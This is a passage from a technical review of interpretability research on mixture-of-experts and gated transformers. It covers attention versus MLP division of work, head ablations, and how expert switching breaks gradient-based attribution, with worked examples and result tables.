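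Smithline and Mascioli found that the advantage held for sums with no carry past the ones digit, with one carry and with two. This is better evidence than the result for the fourth digit, where the advantage was largest. The fourth digit depends on a carry through the whole number, but it is 0 for all but seven of the 1,000 possible inputs, so a model can get it right without tracking carries.

The class imbalance also explains why the plain dense model scored 32.3% when its attention was removed instead. A model would get that score by always writing 0 for the fourth digit and guessing the other three.

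### Narrow MLPs, random routers and top-2 selection

An MoE layer differs from a dense MLP in three ways that could cause the shift. Each token has fewer neurons available, different tokens use different neurons, and a trained router chooses the experts for each token. Smithline and Mascioli separated these factors by training more models on add-7.

| MLP design | Active neurons per token | Accuracy without the MLP |
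|---|---|---|
| Plain, dense | 256 | 11.9% |
| Plain, dense and narrow | 64 | 23.7% |
| Four experts, one active, trained router | 64 | 44.3% |
| Four experts, one active, frozen random router | 64 | 49.1% |
| Four experts, two active, trained router | 128 | 18.7% |

The narrow MLP has as many neurons as one expert, and every token uses the same neurons. It accounts for about 12 points of the 32-percentage-point difference between the dense and MoE models. The remaining 21 points appear when the model has four such MLPs and divides the tokens among them.

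Training the router did not measurably add to this effect. Attention alone did at least as well when the router weights were frozen at their random starting values as when they were trained. The results varied so much between runs that the experiment could have missed a benefit of about ten points from training the router, but learned routing cannot be the main cause of the effect.

A frozen router is a fixed linear map, so it sends identical vectors to the same expert rather than picking one at random each time. The embeddings, attention and experts can all adapt to its choices during training. The control shows that the router does not need to learn, but the model still applies different computations to different tokens.

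Some trained routers did learn to divide tokens between experts in a meaningful way. In one run with gated experts, a single expert received 88% of the tokens that required adding 7. Across the five runs, removing the expert that handled most of these tokens lowered accuracy on them by an average of 38 points, but lowered accuracy on tokens that required adding 1 by only 6. How much the experts specialised varied greatly between runs. Experts can therefore specialise without that specialisation causing work to move into attention.

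Learned routing had a clearer benefit on modular addition. All five models with trained routers reached 99% accuracy within about 10,000 passes through the training data. Four of the five with random routers reached it after roughly 25,000 to 40,000 passes, and the fifth never did.

The model with two active experts suggests that the effects of width and of dividing tokens among experts don't simply add up. It still sends tokens to different combinations of experts, yet without its MLP it did worse than the narrow dense model. Dividing the tokens seems to shift work to attention mainly when each token gets very few neurons. The gated experts followed the same pattern, and their accuracy without the MLP fell from 41.7% to 18.3% when Smithline and Mascioli made each expert as wide as the whole gated MLP.

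This last comparison is closer to the choice developers face, because they often compare an MoE model with a dense model that needs the same computation per token rather than one with the same total parameters. At equal computation, the shift into attention was small.

The experts were able to do the work that moved to attention. When the researchers froze attention at its random starting values and trained everything else, all four designs still reached 100% on add-7. They conjecture that gradient descent moves work to attention when the MLP gives each token few neurons, even if the MLP could eventually learn the task.

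All these models have one layer, and the main results come from models without normalisation. Adding normalisation preserved the pattern but reduced the differences.

### Two ways to count

Every model failed the counting task without its MLP, whatever the MLP's design. The design may still have changed how work is divided between attention and the MLP, because a model can count in two different ways. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) describes both for one-layer models with plain MLPs.

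In *relation-based counting*, attention compares the tokens. Suppose each token attends equally to every copy of itself and to a special marker at the start of the sequence, and to nothing else. The marker then gets a weight of 1/2 if the token occurs once and 1/4 if it occurs three times. The count is now a single number in the stream, which one MLP neuron can read. A trained model with only two MLP neurons reached 99.9% accuracy with a similar strategy.

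In *inventory-based counting*, attention only averages the whole sequence, and the MLP makes the comparison, for which it needs one neuron per symbol in the alphabet. For example, a sequence of ten symbols might contain three Bs and two Ds, with each symbol represented by a unit vector perpendicular to the others. At a B position, the stream contains the token's own B vector plus the average, so its components are 1.3 along B and 0.2 along D. If each neuron subtracts a threshold of 1, only the B neuron is active, and it outputs 0.3, which encodes the count. This is computation selection in a plain MLP, since the token's identity determines which neuron is active.

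In a model that uses softmax, leaving out the marker can rule out one of these strategies. The weights on a symbol's copies then sum to one however many copies there are, so the count is lost. Behrens and colleagues found that softmax models without the marker counted reliably only when the number of MLP neurons and the embedding width were both at least the number of distinct symbols.

To see which strategy their own models used, Smithline and Mascioli trained linear probes to read the count from the stream just after attention. They also measured how many MLP neurons responded strongly to particular symbols.

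| MLP design | Count readable after attention | Neurons selective for a symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, dense | 75.5% | 33% |
| Plain experts | 90.3% | 50% |
| Gated, dense | 28.2% | 93% |
| Gated experts | 36.6% | 96% |

Experts again shifted some of the work toward attention, while gates shifted more of it toward the MLP. In the gated models, most of the count became readable only after the MLP, which suggests they used an inventory. A gated neuron suits this strategy because its gate can detect the symbol while its value branch reads the count.

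The probes may exaggerate the difference. A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum of the residual stream can extract, while a gated MLP can also multiply two such sums. Attention in the gated models might therefore have prepared the count in a form that the MLP could use but the probe could not detect.

The counting task shows a limit of the main result. Attention can take over work from the MLP, but the model works without the MLP only if attention can do the rest of the task alone. When either part is trained while the other stays frozen at random values, the model can still count, with accuracy above 94% in every design. But those models still contain the frozen part, and a model that learned to use both parts fails when one is removed.

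### Gating spreads a pattern across neurons

On the two addition tasks, gates did not move work into attention, but they changed how the MLP represented the addition. Transformers often learn modular addition by representing numbers as waves. In a plain MLP, a neuron's activation may rise and fall at one main frequency as the sum goes from 0 to 112. Smithline and Mascioli measured the fraction of each neuron's variation that came from its strongest frequency, which would be 1 for a neuron that followed a single wave.

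The average was 0.34 for the plain dense MLP and 0.48 for plain experts, but only 0.17 for the gated MLP and 0.16 for gated experts. The gated models still contained the waves, as combinations of many neurons. The score along the direction in which activations varied most was 0.49 for the gated MLP and 0.41 for the plain MLP.

The multiplication in the gated MLP causes the drop. In one trained model, the gate branch scored 0.36 and the value branch 0.37, but their product scored 0.22. Multiplying two waves produces two new ones, at the sum and the difference of their frequencies:

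$$\cos(3s)\cos(5s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(8s).$$

Even if both branches followed a single frequency, the neuron's activation would still contain two, so examining such a model neuron by neuron would make its computation seem less orderly than it is.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Abedsoltan and colleagues, in which gated neurons responded more exclusively to one cluster of inputs than plain neurons did. The tasks probably explain the difference. The inputs in that experiment fell into separate clusters, and the counting task has separate symbols, for which gated neurons were also highly selective. Modular addition has no separate cases for a gate to distinguish.

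### Training with one part frozen

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-style models, which have gated MLPs. In one version, they froze the query and key matrices at random values and trained the rest. This model found the right value in a list of key-value pairs 97% of the time. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 21.5, compared with 16.1 for a fully trained model.

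A model with fixed random query and key matrices can still learn where to attend, because queries and keys also depend on the residual stream. The embeddings, value matrices and MLPs can learn to write signals to the stream that make the fixed matrices produce useful attention. Together these parts steer attention on a large scale, but the experiment does not isolate the MLPs' contribution. When the researchers fixed the attention weights themselves, so that no block could influence them, accuracy on the retrieval task fell to 11% and perplexity rose to about 41.7.

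Freezing the MLPs instead left retrieval at 100% but badly damaged memory. In a memorisation test, the model recalled 19% of random pairs, compared with 100% for the standard model and 69% for the one with frozen queries and keys. This is partly because freezing the MLPs left only half as many parameters to train, but the model also stored less per trainable parameter (1.13 bits compared with 2.98). Dong and colleagues conclude that attention handles most of the reasoning over the context, while the MLPs store knowledge in collaboration with attention.

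### Dense and MoE models during pretraining

Such a controlled test is harder to run on a pretrained language model. Removing every MLP from a deep model would break it, so researchers compare smaller interventions in existing dense and MoE models.

In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo-7B, a dense model, and OLMoE-1B-7B, an MoE model of similar total size, through training, using 906 prompts about relations such as a country and its capital. They scored each neuron by how much adding its output to the stream raised the log-probability of the correct answer, and divided attention heads into comparable units.

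The average importance of attention fell only slightly in OLMoE, from 0.32 to about 0.29, while in OLMo it declined steadily. This fits the small-model result that attention remains more important when the MLP is sparse.

The researchers also removed the most important parts of each model. The table shows the average drop in how often the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

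| What they removed | OLMoE (MoE) | OLMo (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| Ten most important heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| Top 1% of MLP neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

Losing ten heads harms OLMoE less than OLMo, which is surprising if OLMoE relies more on attention, especially since ten heads are 4% of its 256 but only 1% of OLMo's 1,024. The two findings could both hold if attention's contribution is spread over many heads in OLMoE. That would differ from the small models, where sparsity concentrated attention's contribution. For the tens and hundreds digits of add-7, the strongest of four heads supplied about 29% of attention's contribution in the plain dense model and 63% in the MoE model.

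Wang and colleagues attribute OLMoE's resilience to its sparse design, but the two models differ in many other ways. OLMoE has half as many layers and uses only about 1.3 billion parameters for each token. It was also trained on twice as many tokens, with more code and mathematics in the data. In the neuron comparison, masking 1% of each model's neurons does not remove the same share of the computation, because most of OLMoE's neurons do not run for a given token.

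### One task, three sets of heads

Even if two models rely equally on attention, their heads may do different things. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared two dense models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, with OLMoE. The main task was to complete sentences that first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a drink to". The correct next word in this case is "Mary".

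Earlier work on GPT-2 Small found several types of head that contribute to this. Previous-token heads attend to the token before the current one. Name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name and copy it. S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name ("John") and suppress it. Xu identified heads with these attention patterns in each model and replaced their outputs with averages. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

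| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (dense) | OLMo 1B (dense) | OLMoE (MoE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| *Accuracy before removal* | *90.4%* | *87.8%* | *58.6%* |

A different type of head matters most in each model. In OLMoE, removing the name movers caused a drop of 18 points, while removing random heads from the same layers caused an average drop of only 0.5, so the larger drop is specific to the name movers.

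This evidence is not enough to attribute OLMoE's pattern to its experts. Pythia and OLMo both have dense MLPs, yet they differ from each other at least as much as OLMo differs from OLMoE. Pythia's training data also differs from that of the other two. Only the comparison between OLMo and OLMoE comes close to isolating the effect of experts, and even those two models come from separate training runs and have very different total sizes.

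Accuracy can also be misleading for OLMoE. The model ranked the correct name above the other one on 99.6% of prompts, and most of its errors came from ranking a function word or punctuation mark above both names. Removing the S-inhibition heads barely changed accuracy but reduced the correct name's lead over the other from 3.95 to 0.95 logits, so these heads still accounted for much of that lead.

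Three further tasks gave a more consistent picture of OLMoE. They were choosing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city. In each task, removing its previous-token heads hurt more than removing the heads that seemed specific to the task:

| Task | Previous-token heads removed | Task-specific heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Later year | −6.0 | −4.6 |
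| Sequence | −57.6 | −1.7 |
| Person and city | −37.6 | −9.2 |

Xu suggests that MoE models build on previous-token heads to perform more complex tasks because experts need a stable source of information about position. This is possible, but the evidence comes from three tasks in one MoE model. Previous-token heads were also the most important type for OLMo on the person-and-city task and for Pythia on the sentence with two names. Training the same architecture several times would help show how much of the difference is chance. In a much smaller model that Xu trained six times, which heads continued repeated patterns changed from run to run.

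*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports "retrieval-transition heads", which are important for multilingual models, in both Phi-3.5-MoE and dense Qwen models. This makes it less likely that a model with experts develops an entirely different set of attention heads.

### Head groups that fail in OLMoE

Xu's comparison started from known types of head. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) instead used an algorithm to find groups of heads that tend to be active together in the same three models, then tested whether each group mattered. For each of 2,000 texts, the method recorded whether each head's attention was more or less focused than usual for that head, and grouped heads that varied together. Xu then set a group's outputs to zero and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing five random sets of heads of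 the same size.

The groups passed all four tests on dense models, though one pass was weak. In the clearest case, removing ten heads from OLMo 1B lowered accuracy on natural text from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing random heads slightly reduced the loss.

On natural text in OLMoE, the method at first found no groups that matched known head types better than chance. Xu then divided the texts into four sets by which experts they used. In one set, the method found groups that matched the known types about as well as those in the dense models did, and better than those from any of ten random divisions. This suggests that the way heads act together depends on the route, but differences between kinds of text could also explain both the different routes and the different attention patterns. Dividing the texts by topic would help distinguish these explanations.

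The resulting group of 22 heads then failed the test. Removing it lowered the loss by 0.65 on the texts used to find it and by 1.25 on the other texts. Removing random sets of heads lowered the loss by only 0.08 and 0.20. Xu concludes that these 22 heads mostly add noise.

The failure on OLMoE is less clear than that description suggests. On the texts where the method found the group, removing it also lowered the correct token's logit by 1.52, which counts as damage under the paper's criteria. The loss could still fall because the logits of competing tokens fell further. Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure and relied on it to pass one of the dense models, so whether OLMoE fails depends partly on which measure takes priority.

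OLMoE may still have important groups of heads, despite the failure on natural text. In the same paper, Xu took five checkpoints from OLMoE's training and removed the heads that would end up attending mainly to the first token. At all five, this hurt accuracy much more than removing random heads did. The failure on natural text involved only one way of finding groups, in one MoE model. The group tested there was larger than three of the four groups in the dense models and less distinct than two of them.

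Removing heads from an MoE model can also change which experts run afterwards, so the measured effect may not come from the heads alone.

### A trigger head and an unexplained MLP share

Comparisons with dense models would be more informative if researchers better understood how dense models divide work between attention and the MLP. A detailed study of three dense models shows how many questions can remain after researchers have located an important attention head.

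In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that connect a model's recognition of a sensitive request to a refusal. He tested Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B with pairs of prompts that had the same form, one sensitive and one ordinary.

In Qwen3-8B, a signal separating the two kinds of prompt emerges in layers 15 and 16. Head 17 in layer 17 attends to the sensitive word and appears to trigger what follows. Frank calls this head a "gate", but it is unrelated to the gate branch of an MLP. It supplies less than 1% of the direct logit attribution and ranks 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads by that measure, so direct attribution alone would not have identified it.

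Frank tested the head's role with activation patching, swapping its output between the two prompts of each pair and measuring how much this changed the model's tendency to continue with an ordinary answer. Putting the head's output from the ordinary prompt into the sensitive one removed 1.13% of the difference in this tendency between the prompts, and the reverse swap reproduced 0.34% of it. These effects are small, but none of 10,000 random reassignments of the signs in the data produced a combined effect as large. Removing the head also reduced the direct contribution of five of the six later heads tested.

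The other two models had a similar arrangement, with the trigger in layer 13. Removing the trigger weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

The MLP blocks supplied about 23% of the direct attribution in Qwen3-8B across 120 varied pairs, and more when the prompts all concerned one topic. MLP blocks also had large effects in patching and removal tests, but Frank has not yet traced these effects to particular features. The main patching test identified the strongest trigger among ten attention heads but did not include MLP blocks, so an MLP block could still have a larger role in starting the process.

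## Why do ablation and attribution mislead when routing can change?

Ablating one component of a mixture-of-experts model can change which experts run in later layers. The measured effect then includes the behaviour of experts that the intact model did not use. Gradient-based attribution methods, by contrast, tend to miss the change of experts entirely.

### One switch between two experts

Suppose an MoE layer has two experts and runs only the one with the higher router score. Expert A has a router score of 1.00 and adds 2 to the answer score, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a rival answer. Expert B has a router score of 0.98 and would subtract 1 from the answer score. An attention head in an earlier layer contributes 0.05 to A's router score and affects nothing else.

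In the intact model, A runs and the answer score is 2. If we ablate the head, A's score falls to 0.95, B runs instead, and the answer score falls by 3 to −1.

A gradient gives a different result. Lowering A's score slightly, to 0.999, leaves A in first place, and its weight stays at 1 because it is the only selected expert. The derivative of the answer score with respect to the head's contribution is therefore zero, so the head appears to do nothing.

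The −3 correctly describes what happens without the head, but it is not a property of the head alone, because it depends on what B would write:

| What B would add to the answer score | Change when we ablate the head |
|---|---|
| −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 5 | +3 |

The head makes the same contribution in every row. The result also depends on how close the scores of A and B were. If B scored 0.90, A would still score higher after the ablation, and the change would be zero in all three rows.

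One way to get a useful derivative is to differentiate the routing margin instead of the model's output. *RouterInterp* (2026) uses this margin, which is the gap between an expert's score and the score it must beat to be selected. If expert A's margin is 0.02 and an attention head contributes 0.05 to it, then without the head the margin would be -0.03 and A would not be selected. A's selection therefore depends on the head, regardless of what expert B would output in its place.

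Real routers often have to choose between experts with nearly equal probabilities. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) averaged routing probabilities by rank in a model that selects eight experts per token. The average fell by more than 3.9 percentage points between ranks 1 and 5, but by less than 1.5 points between ranks 5 and 32. The cutoff after rank 8 lies in the second range, where the probabilities are close enough that small changes can alter which experts are selected.

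Rounding errors alone can change which experts are selected when router scores are nearly tied, as *MoE Pretraining* (2026) notes. This causes trouble in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another computes the training update. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that selects one expert per token, and reports that small numerical differences between the two programs can send a token to different experts and so change its logits. The developers fixed this by making the training program reuse the experts selected during generation. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) uses a similar fix that keeps the recorded experts but recomputes their weights.

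The guarantee that similar inputs go to the same experts holds only for changes smaller than half the gap at the cutoff. In the two-expert example, half the gap is 0.01. *ReMoE* (2026) also proves this guarantee for routing probabilities.

### Predicting the effect of replacing an expert

Activation patching requires a separate run for each component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching from a gradient. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$ and $M$ is the measure of success, the estimate is $\nabla M \cdot \delta$.

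Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this estimate fails mainly because the rest of the network responds nonlinearly to the change. Their correction adds a term with second derivatives:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. For large changes, they split $\delta$ into several steps and apply the formula at each one. Five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Their error bound assumes that $M$ responds smoothly, which holds for softmax and SiLU but not for a top-$k$ choice of experts.

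Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which select eight experts per layer from 256 and 128 respectively. For 158 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, they replaced an active expert with an inactive one at the last position of the prompt, in one, two or three chosen layers, and measured the change in the answer score. Later layers outside the chosen three could select different experts in response.

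Their predictor adds an estimate of these later switches to the second-order formula. It works as follows:

1. One run of the intact model provides the router scores, the outputs of candidate experts (including unselected ones), and derivatives that link each expert's output to later router scores and to the answer score.
2. For a given replacement, the predictor estimates the new scores at the next router and applies the model's own top-$k$ rule to them. If a different expert comes in, its recorded output counts toward the answer and toward the scores at later routers.
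3. A second pass keeps the original experts in the later layers and lets only their weights change.
4. The difference between the two passes estimates the effect of switching, and the predictor adds it to the second-order estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = \hat\Delta_{\text{second-order}} + S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{fixed}}.$$

In the two-expert example, the second-order estimate is 0, $S_{\text{free}}$ is −3 and $S_{\text{fixed}}$ is 0, so the prediction is exactly −3. In a real model the prediction is only approximate, because it uses expert outputs recorded in the intact run, and an expert's output changes when its input does. The predictor has no parameters fitted to measured effects.

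The table gives the average error in logits. The baseline is Zhang and Wang's method with five steps.

| Model and benchmark | Always predicting no change | Five-step baseline | With switching estimate | Reduction from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.6, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0768 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 | 61.7% |
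| Gemma4, MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 | 47.4% |
| Gemma4, SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 | 43.0% |
| Gemma4, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.2757 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 | 22.4% |

On Qwen's MMLU-Pro questions, the baseline's error was still half as large as that of always predicting no change.

The errors also affect which replacements look important. On 24 of the questions, Xu and colleagues used each method to pick the five most influential of 32 combined replacements. On Qwen, the baseline identified 63.3% of the true top five and the new predictor identified 79.2%. On Gemma, the shares were 78.3% and 83.3%, a gain about as large as its standard error.

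### Keeping the later experts fixed

The improved predictions suggest that expert switching causes much of the baseline's error. To test this more directly, Xu and colleagues repeated the replacements in the actual models on the same 24 questions, but forced the later layers to keep their original experts. The weights given to those experts could still change, as could everything else in the model.

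| | Qwen3.6, free | Qwen3.6, fixed | Gemma4, free | Gemma4, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's average error | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |
| Average size of the measured effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |

With the later experts fixed, the baseline's error fell on every question, by a factor of about 220 on Qwen and 90 on Gemma. The effects kept 91.2% of their average size on Qwen and 92.8% on Gemma, so the error did not fall merely because the effects shrank. For replacements like these, the derivatives capture the response of attention, normalisation and routing weights almost perfectly, and nearly all of the error comes from later layers changing experts.

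The 91.2% compares average effect sizes, which can stay the same even when individual effects change, so it does not show that switching accounts for only 8.8% of the effect. Suppose two replacements have effects of 0.15 and 0.05 with free routing, and 0.05 and 0.15 with fixed experts. The average size is 0.10 in both cases, but each effect has changed by 0.10. Similarly, in Qwen, the free and fixed effects of the same replacement differed by 0.0583 on average, more than half the average free effect. That difference is close to the baseline's error of 0.0553, as we would expect if the baseline accurately predicted the fixed-expert effect instead of the free-routing effect it was meant to predict.

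Taking more gradient samples did not solve the problem. On a subset of the combined replacements, going from five steps to 20 left Qwen's error at about 0.0569 and lowered Gemma's only slightly, from about 0.115 to 0.113. The two-expert example shows why. Suppose we remove the head's contribution gradually, with $t$ going from 0 to 1. The answer score $f(t)$ is 2 until $t = 0.4$, when A's score has fallen by 0.02. After that it is −1. The slope is zero on both sides of the switch, so five samples add up to zero, and so do a million. For a path with a finite number of switches at points $\tau_j$, the total change is

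$$f(1)-f(0)=\int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt+\sum_j\left[f(\tau_j^+)-f(\tau_j^-)\right].$$

The bracketed terms are the jumps, where $\tau_j^-$ and $\tau_j^+$ denote the points just before and just after a switch. The baseline recomputes the routing at every sample, but each derivative describes only the experts selected at that point, so more samples improve the estimate of the integral but never include the jumps.

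The size of the improvement depends on numerical precision. The main results use 32-bit numbers, but in earlier measurements with a 16-bit format, the new predictor reduced the error on MMLU-Pro by only about 6% on Qwen and 14% on Gemma. The predictor is also much slower than the experiment it predicts. Running all 32 combined replacements on Qwen takes about 2.3 seconds per question, while the predictor takes 67 seconds of preparation and another 44 seconds for the second derivatives. For now, it is mainly useful for finding where gradient estimates go wrong.

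### When the parts do not add up to the whole

Integrated gradients, the method that adds up gradients between a neutral baseline and the real input, has a built-in check. If $A_i$ is the credit given to input $i$, the credits should add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x)-f(x_0),$$

where $x$ is the real input and $x_0$ the baseline. This property, called completeness, depends on the output changing smoothly along the path.

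Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested it on OLMoE, using 60 questions and a baseline in which every token embedding was zero. In one version, the routers chose experts again at each step from the baseline to the real input. In the other, the routers kept the experts chosen for the real input, and only the weights given to them could change. The table shows the median gap between the sum of the credits and the change in the output, as a percentage of that change.

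| Steps along the path | Experts chosen afresh | Experts frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With free routing, the gap was 56% at 20 steps, so adding steps widened the gap at first. Freezing the routing gave a smaller gap on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200 steps. The implementation passed a check on a linear model, where the credits should add up exactly.

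Freezing the experts did not restore completeness, and in smaller tests on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, neither the frozen nor the unfrozen version reached a low gap. The frozen gap on OLMoE was still shrinking at 200 steps, so some of it may come from using too few steps. Moving from zero embeddings to a real text also changes far more than replacing a few experts at one position, which may be why fixing the experts worked so much better for Xu and colleagues.

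Freezing the routing can shrink the gap without better explaining the original change. Suppose the baseline input selects expert B, which writes −1, and the real input selects expert A, which writes 2, as before. The output changes by 3, but the gradients add up to zero. If we freeze the choice of A, the output is 2 at both ends, so there is no change to explain. The credits are now complete, but they leave out the switch from B to A that produced the original difference.

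A large gap also doesn't make the attributions useless. Nguyen removed input tokens in order of their credit, and this ranking did better than random orderings on 91% of targets. When he added tokens back, it did better on 78%. Random order is a weak baseline, but the size of the gap barely predicted how well a ranking performed.

### Frozen and free routing answer different questions

Free routing answers the question "What would the model do if this component were missing or different?" Frozen routing answers "How much does this component contribute through the experts that the model selected on this input?" Both have correct answers in the two-expert example, but the answers differ:

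| What we remove | Change with free routing | Change with frozen routing |
|---|---|---|
| The head's contribution to A's score | −3 | 0 |
| Expert A's output | −3 | −2 |

When we remove expert A with free routing, B takes its place and the answer score falls from 2 to −1. With frozen routing, nothing replaces A and the score falls to 0.

A developer who wants to delete an expert should measure the effect with routing free to change, because the finished model will reroute that expert's tokens. A researcher who wants to know how the selected experts produced a particular output needs routing held fixed. Comparing the two measurements shows how much of an effect depends on changes in routing. The comparison could help explain why removing a group of 22 attention heads from OLMoE lowered its loss, since those heads may have been affecting which experts ran. Fixed routing has a drawback, though,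 because an expert may receive an input that the router would have sent elsewhere.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the correct answer and "Milan" as the rival. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, which weakened the preference for the correct answer, and then restored parts of the original computation at the last position.

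In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring the output of the MoE block in layer 44 raised the answer score by 0.901. Restoring expert 69's contribution alone raised it by 0.463, which was 0.400 more than the average for the other active experts in that layer. In Mixtral, restoring the block's output in layer 19 raised the score by 0.457, but the expert chosen for testing did worse than the other active experts. The pair of experts that the router had selected did better than random pairs, so the effect can be attributed more clearly to the pair than to either expert in it.

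Lu and colleagues call their expert effects "conditional fixed-routing quantities". When they subtract an expert, no other expert replaces it and the remaining weights stay the same. If expert 69 were actually deleted, the router would select the next-ranked expert instead, so their result does not show that the block would lose half of its contribution. Routing can also change between the clean and noisy runs. If the noise makes the router drop expert 69, its contribution in the noisy run counts as zero, so restoring it partly reverses the routing change.

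### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Researchers make a similar choice when they freeze attention. In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced a way to draw attribution graphs of a model's computation on one prompt. They replaced the MLPs with transcoders, used the active transcoder neurons, called features, as the graph's nodes, and froze every attention pattern at its observed values. Each feature's input on that prompt is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, which the graph can show separately.

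The attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but "not why the model moved that information". For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction but does not show why the heads attended to that word, which is the central step in an induction circuit. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the option labelled B without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

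This choice hides how MLPs steer attention. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that would contribute 4 and 0, so its output is 2. An MLP then raises the first position's final score by 2. The attention weights become about 0.88 and 0.12, and the output rises to 3.52. A graph that freezes the new weights attributes none of this 1.52 increase to the MLP. The GPT-2 neurons that weaken heads by sending their attention to the first token would look inactive in such a graph if that were their only effect.

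In a follow-up, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. If the streams at the query and key positions are sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features,

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\;v_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,v_j,$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of features at the query and key positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing the aunt-and-uncle features at the "Sally" position, only in the attention scores of selected heads, stopped the model from predicting "Sally". The formula explains each score but not the competition between positions in the softmax.

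Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads compensate when the selected heads stop attending to "Sally". Free attention therefore made each head look less important than it did with the others frozen. In the two-expert example, free routing made the head look more important, so the direction of the difference depends on how the rest of the model responds.

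Attention weights change smoothly with their scores, so a method that doesn't freeze them can include their effect in its gradients. But when expert selection is a hard choice, gradients don't capture a switch from one expert to another, even if the router isn't frozen.

### Dividing the credit for a product

A gated MLP has no hard switch, and both of its branches have useful derivatives. But each neuron multiplies a gate factor $g$ by a value score $u$, and there is no unique way to divide credit for the product between them.

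Suppose $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, so the activation is 6. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole activation, so each has an effect of 6, and the two effects add up to 12. Multiplying each factor by its derivative gives the same result, because the derivative with respect to $g$ is 2 and the derivative with respect to $u$ is 3. To make the credits add up to 6, a method needs a convention:

| Method | Credit to the gate | Credit to the value | Total |
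|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each factor separately | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Split equally | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Give everything to the value | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use the equal split to avoid "spurious doubling". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to gated MLPs by replacing the product with

$$\tfrac12\,g\,u+\tfrac12\,[g\,u]_{\text{frozen}}.$$

The value of this expression is still 6, but the frozen half has no gradient, so each factor's credit falls from 6 to 3.

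Giving all the credit to the value branch also has a rationale. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) defended this rule for an older type of gated network that processes text one token at a time, arguing that a gate controls the flow of information but is not itself the information. They tested each method on a sentiment task by deleting the words it rated most important. Crediting only the gated signal identified influential words, while splitting credit equally between gate and signal did little better than chance.

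Their mathematical argument does not carry over to SwiGLU. It depends on which factor must change to bring the product to zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so only the signal can make the product zero. In a SwiGLU neuron, a gate score of zero also makes the activation zero. When the gate is well open, the two branches enter the product almost symmetrically, which favours the equal split.

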